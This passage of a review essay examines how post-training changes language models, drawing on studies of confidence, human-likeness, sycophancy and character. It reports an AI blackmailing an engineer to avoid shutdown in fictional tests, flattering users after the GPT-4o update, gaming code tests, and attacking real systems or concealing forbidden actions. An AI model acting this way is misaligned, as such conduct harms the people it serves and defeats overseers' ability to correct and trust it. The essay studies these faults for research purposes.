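| OLMo 2 7B | Chat messages | 48 | 58 |

Sensitivity fell after fine-tuning in 14 of 18 comparisons, by 0.34 on average, which would take a model from 50% to about 40%. OLMo 2 on chats was one of the exceptions. Rewording the prompt changed many of the individual results, but sensitivity still fell on average.

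These scores describe graded preferences, but the model's yes-or-no verdict often didn't vary at all. In most tests, the model gave the same answer for more than 95% of the texts. Classifiers that only counted words did about as well as the probes, so the probes' results don't require a deep understanding of authorship. The information also didn't always survive post-training intact. In four of the six model families, probes at the position where the model produces its answer did worse afterward on at least one set of texts.

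The second task, which gave the opposite result, asked models whether statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China" were true. Probes separated true from false perfectly in every base model, but the OLMo 2 base model's own answers scored only 71%, and the Apertus base model's 27%, well below chance. A probe trained on statements without "not" ranked the negated statements backwards, as if it registered only whether the city and the country belonged together, which may explain the low scores. Instruction tuning raised the two models' scores to 99% and nearly 100%. The Qwen3 and OLMo 3 base models already judged these statements perfectly before post-training.

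Laubrock then swapped activations between the base and instruction-tuned versions of OLMo 2 and Apertus. Halfway through the network, swapping the activations for the text being judged didn't change the models' answers about authorship. Swapping the activations for the question and answer cue that followed the text transferred most or all of the difference between the two versions' answers. By that depth, training had changed how the model used the text to answer the question.

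Below that depth, however, part of the change in Apertus's authorship answers came from the numbers for the text. In OLMo 2, up to 82% of the improvement on negated statements first appeared in the numbers for the statement. These results only partly support the superficial alignment hypothesis. Post-training left most of the information about a text in place, but it changed early and middle layers as well as the final output, and it could make a judgement much better or much worse.

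### Confident errors after tuning

In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) asked five base models and their post-trained versions 22,267 factual questions from PopQA and TriviaQA, and counted the wrong answers to which each model gave a probability of at least 95%. The last two columns of the table, calculated from their counts, show the share of all answers with a probability of at least 95% that were wrong.

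| Model | Confident errors before | After | Increase | Wrong share before | Wrong share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 97 | 1,366 | 14.1 times | 3.9% | 24.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 50 | 1,768 | 35.4 times | 2.6% | 25.6% |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 38 | 596 | 15.7 times | 2.6% | 10.7% |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 56 | 560 | 10.0 times | 3.2% | 10.5% |
| Qwen3-14B | 104 | 2,061 | 19.8 times | 3.7% | 23.5% |

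Tuned models gave more high-probability answers of every kind, including correct ones, which explains part of the increase in confident errors. But a larger share of those answers was wrong, so calibration got worse. When Huang and colleagues sampled ten more answers to the same questions, the tuned models repeatedly gave the same false answer for 68.4% of their confident errors. Kalai and colleagues tested a remedy that asks the model twice and has it abstain if the answers differ, but this would miss most errors like these.

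The tuned models received their questions in a chat format, which might itself have raised the probabilities. To control for this, Huang and colleagues gave three tuned models a bare question followed by "A:".

| Model | Base model | Tuned, chat format | Tuned, bare prompt | Bare prompt against base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 63 | 1,630 | 864 | 13.7 times |
| LLaMA-3-8B | 18 | 637 | 108 | 6.0 times |
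| Qwen3-8B | 92 | 924 | 378 | 4.1 times |

The paper's introduction gives the range as 4.1 to 6.0 times, which leaves out Mistral-7B. These counts also don't support its claim that most of the increase comes from changes in the models' parameters, since removing the chat format eliminated 47% of the confident errors in Mistral-7B, 59% in Qwen3-8B and 83% in LLaMA-3-8B. The bare prompts also differed from the base models' prompts, which included two solved examples and an instruction to give only a name.

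Some of the paper's figures conflict. The LLaMA-3.1-8B base model has 38 confident errors in the main comparison, 23 in a breakdown by question set and 63 in a comparison of training stages. Its accuracy falls after tuning in the main comparison but rises in the breakdown. Confident errors increase in all three comparisons, but the exact multiples are uncertain.

The measure of confidence has its own problems. For an answer of $T$ tokens, it is the geometric mean of the token probabilities,

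$$\bar p=\Big(\prod_{t=1}^{T}p_t\Big)^{1/T}.$$

Once a model has written the first part of a name, the rest is often nearly certain. If the first of three tokens has a probability of 0.86 and the others 1, then $\bar p$ is 0.951, and the answer counts as 95% confident. Longer answers can make a model seem less confident than it is, because there are many ways to word a sentence. One version of Mistral-7B had 186 confident errors as a base model and 13 after instruction tuning, when it had started to answer in full sentences.

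A comparison on LLaMA-3.1-8B avoids most of this problem, because the answers stayed about three tokens long. Confident errors rose from 63 in the base model to 258 after instruction tuning, 621 after preference training and 852 after reinforcement learning with checkable rewards. The model's probabilities for the first token also became more concentrated at each stage.

Reward training also changes what the probabilities mean. Suppose a model's training text makes one birthday 40% likely and spreads the rest over many other dates. A calibrated predictor gives that date a probability of 40%. If only correct answers earn a reward, the best strategy is to give that date every time, so its probability rises to 100% even though it is still right only 40% of the time. The probability then shows how likely the model is to give an answer and no longer estimates whether the answer is true. A tuned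 model might still express doubt in words, but these prompts asked only for a name. The result matters most to developers who use token probabilities to decide which answers a person should check.

### Predicting what people do

A base model learns to predict text that people wrote, including their mistakes. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026), in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, tested how much of this ability remains after post-training. They assembled written records of psychology experiments with 208,021 participants and about 26 million responses, and measured the loss of Qwen, Llama and OLMo models on each response. In one experiment, people decided whether strings of letters were English words, and one participant rejected "seaplane". A model has to give such errors some probability to predict people well, even though a good assistant has no reason to make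 them.

The base model predicted human behavior better than its post-trained version in almost every comparison. The average difference was small, at 0.11 standard deviations for instruction-tuned models and 0.14 for reasoning models. But it grew from 0.02 in the Qwen2 generation to 0.16 in Qwen3.5, even though newer base models predicted behavior better than older ones. The difference was largest in experiments on language and reasoning.

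Lost variety can't be the whole reason post-trained models do worse at predicting human responses. These models concentrate their probability on one response, while people vary. If that were the only problem, a model's most probable response would match the human one at least as often after post-training as before. Binz and colleagues found that it matched less often.

A model can also be human-like in how it arranges concepts. In *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in Large Language Models*, Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues (2025) asked 77 models which of two things, such as a banjo and a car, was more similar to a third. They used the answers to map how each model arranges concepts, then compared the maps with one built from people's judgements. The instruction-tuned models matched people better than the base models did. However, the two groups contained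 different models, and the base models may have done worse partly because they were poor at following the instructions. Post-training could still plausibly bring a model's concepts closer to people's while making it worse at predicting the errors people make.

### What released checkpoints can show about cause

When a base model and its tuned version respond differently to the same prompt, the training between them caused the difference. The comparison doesn't show which part of that training was responsible, because developers change the data, the objective and the settings together and often publish little about them. The same prompt may also suit one version better than the other. Many recent base models have already been trained on text that resembles instructions, which Laubrock suggests is why Qwen3 and OLMo 3 could judge negated statements before any post-training. Comparing such models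 with their tuned versions may understate how far a pure text predictor is from an assistant.

Checkpoints from each training stage help identify which stage caused a change. For models whose developers had released these checkpoints, Laubrock could trace most of the decline in authorship judgements to instruction tuning. But each stage starts from the model the previous one produced, so the rise from 258 to 621 confident errors in LLaMA-3.1-8B doesn't show what preference training would have done if applied directly to the base model.

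To isolate a cause, Laubrock fine-tuned copies of the OLMo 2 base model on the same 20,000 conversations and added about 2,000 judgements of who wrote a German news article. Correct labels raised the score to 94% on the newspaper passages and 84% on the textbook summaries, while random labels left both near 50%. On chat messages, the copies trained with correct labels fell to 34%, because the features that mark AI-written news are misleading in chats. Measurements with probes showed that the models' internal information about the texts was almost unchanged. A small amount of training data can therefore determine how a model uses the information it represents.

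Laubrock searched the 939,344 conversations used to tune OLMo 2 and found thousands of requests to judge whether statements were true, but none to judge whether an AI had written a text. This fits the model's improvement at the first task and its decline at the second. But the copy trained only on the 20,000 conversations didn't show the decline that the developers' full training had produced, so the cause of that decline remains unknown.

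Huang and colleagues changed the loss used in direct preference optimisation, which rewards a wider gap between the preferred and rejected responses however wide the gap already is. They capped the gap, with a lower cap where the starting model was less certain. After one pass through the data, a tuned Mistral-7B had 1,630 confident errors with the standard method and 1,591 with the cap, so the cap made little difference. After eight passes, the figures were 2,409 and 1,559. This is direct evidence that an unlimited preference objective can cause confident errors.

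Binz and colleagues tested Centaur, a model fine-tuned on records of human choices. In experiments outside its training data, it predicted people better than it had before fine-tuning, by an average of 0.28 standard deviations. So post-training doesn't have to make a model worse at predicting people. The loss in ordinary assistants probably comes from training them to give helpful and correct responses.

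## Unexpected behaviour in use and attempts to trace its source

Laubrock could trace a decline in some open models to instruction tuning because their developers had released a copy from each stage of training. People who report a fault in a commercial assistant usually have only the finished product and a record of what it wrote. Two well-known cases show how much people can learn from that evidence: court filings with invented citations, and an update to GPT-4o that made it flatter its users.

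### Invented citations in court filings

In 2023, two New York lawyers whose client was suing the airline Avianca filed a brief that relied on court decisions ChatGPT had made up. One of the lawyers had asked ChatGPT for rulings to support an argument about the time limit for suing. When he asked whether one of the decisions was real, ChatGPT replied that it was. The judge fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000. Lawyers in many countries have since made the same mistake, and a public database run by the legal researcher Damien Charlotin listed hundreds of such cases by the end of 2025.

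Pretraining can explain why the invented citations look right. In legal briefs, a citation usually follows a claim about the law, and its format is easy to predict: two names, a volume, a page, a court and a year. It is much harder to predict whether such a ruling exists. A base model continuing a brief will therefore tend to produce text in the form of a citation even if it has learned no suitable ruling. The proof that calibrated base models must make some false statements applies only partly here, since important rulings appear many times in the training text.

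Later training could also be responsible, since it may favour guessing over "I don't know". It may also have taught ChatGPT to accept false premises, as InstructGPT did. A lawyer who asks for rulings that support an argument presupposes that such rulings exist. ChatGPT's assurance that the decision was real might come from imitating confident writing or from training on people's approval. The lack of a legal database in which ChatGPT could look up the case also contributed.

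The number of cases doesn't help to choose between these explanations, because it grows when more lawyers use AI and when judges check more citations, and it leaves out invented rulings that lawyers caught before filing. To find the stage responsible, someone would have to ask the same legal questions of a base model and of copies saved after each later training stage, with and without search, and count the invented rulings.

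### The flattering GPT-4o update

OpenAI explained the second case in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). On 24 and 25 April 2025, the company released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. By OpenAI's account, the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. The company changed the model's standing instructions on the night of Sunday 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

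The update combined several changes, including better use of feedback, ChatGPT's memory of the user and more recent data. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery, and that the ratings probably made this worse because they can favour agreeable responses. OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, had said more simply that the update relied too much on short-term feedback.

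Each change had looked beneficial when tested alone. An example with invented numbers shows how that can happen. Suppose the original reward gives an honest reply 1 point more than a flattering one, and each of three changes adds 0.4 points to the flattering reply. Suppose also that the two replies were equally likely before training and that the penalty weight $\beta$ is 0.1. The formula for the best possible model after preference training then gives these results:

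| Changes included | Honest reply's lead in reward | Probability of the flattering reply |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | 0.005% |
| One | 0.6 | 0.25% |
| Two | 0.2 | 12% |
| All three | −0.2 | 88% |

A developer who tested each change separately would find almost no flattery.

OpenAI also tested the combined update, but the tests a model must pass before release did not include one for flattery. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off. The company released the update because a trial with a small number of users gave good results. That trial measured thumbs-up ratings and users' preferences, among other things, so it would favour flattery, as the new reward would, if people rated flattery highly at the time.

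This case points to post-training much more clearly than the court filings point to any stage of training. The previous version of the model behaved better, and OpenAI says each such update involves new post-training. The case also shows that human approval, like the likelihood of a text, is an imperfect measure of usefulness. A base model may continue a user's bad plan because people on the web write such things, while a model trained on approval may praise the plan because praise earns a higher rating.

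The evidence for the thumbs-up reward's particular role is weaker. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and reported no experiment that removed one change and kept the rest.

### Does each training signal leave its own kind of fault?

Some AI safety researchers argue that the kind of fault a model shows is a clue to the training signal that produced it. They distinguish four signals:

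| Training signal | Expected fault | Suggested example |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting text, in pretraining and instruction tuning | Any vice found in human writing | Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which in 2023 urged a journalist to leave his wife |
| Human approval | Flattery | GPT-4o in April 2025 |
| Automatic checks, such as tests of code | Doing whatever passes the check, including cheating | Models that broke into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests in 2026 |
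| Approval by another model | Deception where the judging model is easy to fool | Agents that present poor work as a success |

The reasoning is that a recognisable fault is unlikely to arise by chance, so something in training must have made it likely. For example, a program that checks code does not reward jealousy or spite, but both are common in novels and web forums, so a model that shows them probably learned them from such text. On this view, more training with one signal produces more of the faults associated with that signal. A model trained with several signals may show different faults in different situations, depending on which kind of training each situation resembles.

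Critics of this scheme point out that other chatbots of 2023 had also learned from human writing, yet none was as hostile as Bing's. Imitation therefore explains why such behaviour was possible, but not why that model showed so much of it. Critics add that human and machine approval are hard to separate, since training on either rewards whatever persuades the grader. Companies often have people grade responses against a written list of criteria, much as a judging model does, and a judging model can imitate human tastes.

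Developers often train one model to imitate another's output, which further complicates tracing a fault to its source. If the first model learned to cheat on tests through reinforcement learning, the second can learn to do the same through next-token prediction alone. A fault can therefore enter through the prediction loss even though it originated in a reward, as supporters of the scheme accept.

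People can easily attribute the same behaviour to different stages, as a study of programming shows. In *Artificial or Just Artful?*, Ben Sghaier, Delcourt and Sahraoui (2025) gave five models 148 hard programming tasks. Without seeing the tests that would check their programs, the models solved between 15.5% and 24.4% on the first attempt. When the prompt included the tests, they solved between 37.2% and 54.7%, a range that includes trials in which the prompt forbade them to use the tests.

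Ben Sghaier and colleagues attribute this to pretraining, which teaches a model to use every clue in the text that improves its predictions. The four-signal scheme would suggest reinforcement learning with automatic checks as the source. The experiment used only finished models, so its results can't distinguish between these explanations. It is also unclear what obeying the instruction would involve, since a human programmer who had read the tests couldn't easily ignore what they revealed about the task.

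The general difficulty is that a cause is a difference between two cases, and an incident supplies only one. For a stage of training $s$, a situation $x$ and a behaviour $b$, the effect of the stage is

$$\Delta_s=P(b\mid x,\ \text{full training})-P(b\mid x,\ \text{the same training without } s).$$

A single incident shows that the first probability is above zero, but not how large it is. The model might behave this way once in three conversations or once in a million. The incident gives no information about the second probability.

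Even a complete set of comparisons may not identify a single cause. In the example of three changes to a reward, removing any one of them cuts the probability of flattery from 88% to 12%, so each appears responsible for 76 percentage points. Adding any one of them to the original reward raises the probability by only about a quarter of a percentage point, because the flattery came from the combination.

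### Changing what the pretraining text says about AI

Researchers who train their own models can make the comparison directly. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) asked whether models behave badly partly because so much of their training text describes AI systems that behave badly. They compared four models with 6.9 billion parameters each, all pretrained on 500 billion tokens and mid-trained on 50 billion.

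The first model learned from ordinary web text. For the second, the team used a list of terms to filter out most discussion of AI, which removed about 9% of the pretraining text, and repeated other documents to fill the gap. The third and fourth learned from ordinary text plus artificial documents, including news articles, research papers and stories, that made up about 1% of the total. In the third model's documents, AI systems made harmful choices, such as deceiving people or seeking power, and in the fourth model's they made good ones.

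The test had 4,174 questions, each describing a situation and offering an AI assistant one acceptable and one harmful action. In one question, the assistant is designing its successor and can secretly make it loyal to the assistant's own goals. Articles and similar sources supplied 2,671 of the questions, and textbooks supplied the other 1,503. The team had generated thousands of artificial documents about situations like those in the first group, but none for the second. The table shows how often each base model chose the harmful action, in percent.

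| Training text | Questions with matching documents | Questions without |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45 | 40 |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31 | 22 |
| Harmful AI added | 51 | 40 |
| Well-behaved AI added | 9 | 6 |

The benefit of the good examples carried over fully to the questions without matching documents, but the damage from the bad examples didn't carry over at all. The damage is hard to interpret even on the matching questions. A model that guessed would choose the harmful action 50% of the time, so a score of 51% doesn't show that the model had acquired a preference for harm. The drop from 45% to 31% in the filtered model is better evidence that ordinary writing about AI makes models worse.

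Tice and colleagues then gave all four models the same instruction tuning and preference training. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on ordinary text still chose the harmful action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model trained on text about well-behaved AI. The difference in pretraining therefore still affected the models' behaviour after training on more than two million example conversations.

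After this later training, the model previously trained on documents about harmful AI unexpectedly did better than the one trained on ordinary text. The team suggests that a model that represents bad behaviour more clearly may be easier to train out of it. Some of the team's other methods of adding such documents did cause lasting harm.

The lasting advantage of the good documents may be smaller in a commercial assistant. The safety examples in the later training mostly concerned dangerous requests and toxic language, while the test concerned deception and the pursuit of power. Post-training that covered those subjects might have closed more of the gap. The test measures which of two described actions a model selects, and a model that selects well might still act badly during a long task. The reported error margins cover variation from changes in the prompt's wording, but not variation from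 training each model again.

Adding the good documents lowered average scores on seven ordinary tests by at most 4 percentage points, and most of the benefit remained when the team added the documents only during mid-training.

### Training on reasons instead of similar cases

Anthropic has run comparable experiments on its own assistant. In tests from 2025, it placed models in fictional workplaces where they could act on their own, and some blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes attempts to find and remove the cause.

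Researchers considered three explanations. First, the training meant to make Claude harmless might have rewarded the behaviour by accident. Second, the behaviour might have spread from training on other skills. Third, the harmlessness training might have covered too little tool use, since nearly all of it consisted of conversations and almost none involved a model using tools to act. In that unfamiliar situation, the model might treat the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and continue it as science fiction usually does.

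Kutasov and colleagues favour the third explanation, partly because Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. This suggests that the effect of the harmlessness training depended partly on the name, although misbehaviour was still fairly common when the AI was called Claude. Further reinforcement learning also reduced the problem, but this is weaker evidence because the exercises were all aimed at harmlessness, so training on other skills could still have caused the problem.

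The remedies were more informative than the diagnosis. These are the rates of harmful action for Claude Sonnet 4, averaged over three scenarios about blackmail, sabotage and framing someone for a crime:

| Further training | Tokens | Harmful actions |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Dilemmas like the test, with good behaviour | about 30 million | 15% |
| The same kind of dilemmas, with responses that also discuss ethics | about 30 million | about 3% |
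| A larger set of the same | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face a dilemma | 3 million | about 1% |

In the second and third rows, the assistant always refused the harmful option, but the two rows differed in the explanation it gave. The advice in the last row was much less like the test, because the user faced the dilemma and the assistant only talked about it. Training on this advice still worked as well as training on 28 times as much text about cases similar to the test. The model trained on the advice also did better than the others in a broader automated check for bad behaviour.

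To produce the examples, Claude drafted each response and then rewrote it to fit the relevant part of its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave and why. When the researchers skipped the rewriting, the rate of harmful actions was 19%, hardly better than with no extra training, so the subject of the advice wasn't enough by itself. This supports their view that the quality of the reasoning mattered, although the rewriting could have improved the responses in other ways.

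The researchers also trained a base model on documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AI characters, then gave it a small amount of ordinary training on conversations. The stories weren't about blackmail, and many described difficult everyday conversations. The rate of blackmail fell from 65% to 19%. In a smaller model, the benefit of the constitution documents lasted through later reinforcement learning. The researchers say they don't know which features of the stories made them effective.

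Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, show more directly how earlier text can change the effect of later training. They trained two copies of a model on different documents, then gave both the same fine-tuning, and the copies adopted different values. The Decoder's *AI models follow their values better when they first learn why* describes a case where the fine-tuning taught a preference for some cheeses over others. One copy had first been trained on documents that attributed the preference to pro-American values, and it later took pro-American positions on policy. The other copy's documents said the cheeses were affordable, and it came to prefer accessible products in art and fashion.

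The Decoder reports that the same method made models facing shutdown less likely to take harmful actions in tests, lowering the average rate from 54% to 7% in Qwen3-32B and from 68% to 5% in Qwen2.5-32B. The researchers didn't test whether the effect survives reinforcement learning. In the cheese experiment, someone trying to trace why the two copies disagreed about politics would find no explanation in the fine-tuning data alone.

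In all these successes, researchers had improved the training by trial and error against particular tests. Experience with full-scale assistants has been less encouraging. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes on behalf of the Anthropic team that studies how models work internally. In December 2026, the team judged that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is an overall judgement without a measured rate, but the team can examine every stage of Claude's training.

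Lindsey also reports a growing need to investigate what caused individual incidents, including cases where models attacked real computer systems or tried to conceal forbidden actions. These investigations often depend on finding out what information a model was using when it acted. Models' written reasoning is becoming a less complete record of this as they solve more problems without writing out the steps, so the team also examines their internal activity.

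### Characters learned in pretraining

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) offers an explanation, also proposed by earlier writers, for why stories about a fictional AI would change how an assistant behaves. To predict a novel, a speech or a forum argument, a model has to represent the people in it, including what they want and how they talk. In pretraining, it therefore learns to continue text in the manner of many characters. Post-training selects and refines one of them, the helpful assistant, and users mostly deal with that character.

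On this account, each training example is evidence about what the assistant is like. If $c$ is a possible character, $x$ a request and $y$ the response in the example, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(c\mid x,y)\propto P(y\mid x,c)\,P(c\mid x).$$

In 2025, researchers trained a model to write insecure code, and it began to express wishes to harm people. The model's inferences about what kind of assistant would write such code help to explain this result. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model starts with a 1% probability that the assistant is malicious, and that a malicious assistant writes insecure code half the time and a well-meaning one 1% of the time. After one insecure program, the probability that the assistant is malicious rises to 34%, and after two it is 96%.

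Now suppose the user has asked for insecure code, perhaps for a lesson on security. Both kinds of programmer would comply, so the example isn't evidence of malice and the probability stays at 1%. Similarly, researchers found that training on the same code didn't make the model broadly malicious when the requests in the training data explicitly asked for insecure code.

Marks and colleagues think it is probably too strong to treat fine-tuning as literally this calculation, but they cite measurements of models' internal activity that fit the general idea. In one study, a pattern of activity that strongly controlled the malicious behaviour was also active when the model read quotations from morally dubious characters in ordinary text. Another study found a direction in models' activity that separates assistant-like characters from others, and the same direction already existed in the base models.

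Some odd remarks by assistants also fit this account. Claude has referred to "our ancestors" when explaining why people crave sugar. When researchers started Claude Opus 4's reasoning with words about hiding a secret goal, the model named the goal as making paperclips, a standard example in writing about dangerous AI. It's hard to see how post-training would have rewarded either remark.

The account could be true and still leave much of an assistant's behaviour unexplained. Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of that behaviour comes from the assistant's character, and they discuss some that seems not to fit. Models have said that 9.11 is larger than 9.9, and strange strings of symbols can make them comply with harmful requests. They attribute such cases to the model's limited ability to portray the character, as when a novelist who is bad at arithmetic writes about a mathematician. This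 explanation is reasonable for a counting error, but if it could be applied to any behaviour unlike a person's, no observation would count against the account.

A fairer test is to predict the effect of some training before carrying it out. Marks and colleagues cite "Alignment Pretraining" as finding that training on descriptions of harmful AI leads to a more harmful assistant. But in that study's main experiment, the assistant trained on those descriptions was less harmful after post-training than the one trained on ordinary text. The account didn't predict this result, though it can accommodate it, for instance if the bad character was easier to rule out during post-training.

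Evidence that the model has aims of its own, separate from any character's, would be a more serious problem. One sign would be consistent goals in text outside a conversation. Given "Please write me a poem about cats" without the usual chat format, Claude Opus 4.6 treated the words as part of a data file and completed the file, much as a base model might. But in another test, a user was tossing a coin to choose between a harmless task and helping to poison a city's water. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued the user's words, it made the coin land on the harmless task 88% of the time and on the harmful one 1% of the time. Over many versions of this test, its base model gave each outcome a probability of about one half.

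The assistant's preferences therefore affected text that wasn't the assistant's. This might mean the trained character influences whatever the model writes, or that post-training has given the model a preference separate from the character.

Another problem for the account would be a mechanism that switches between characters to serve a goal that none of them has. Marks and colleagues imagine a model trained to keep users talking, which learns to adopt whichever personality holds a particular user's attention. They also point out that programs trained by reinforcement learning from scratch have mastered chess and Go without any human characters to imitate, so training on rewards can produce goal-directed behaviour by itself. They expect that much more post-training could make the account less accurate, but they saw no clear sign of this during 2025, when developers greatly increased post-training.
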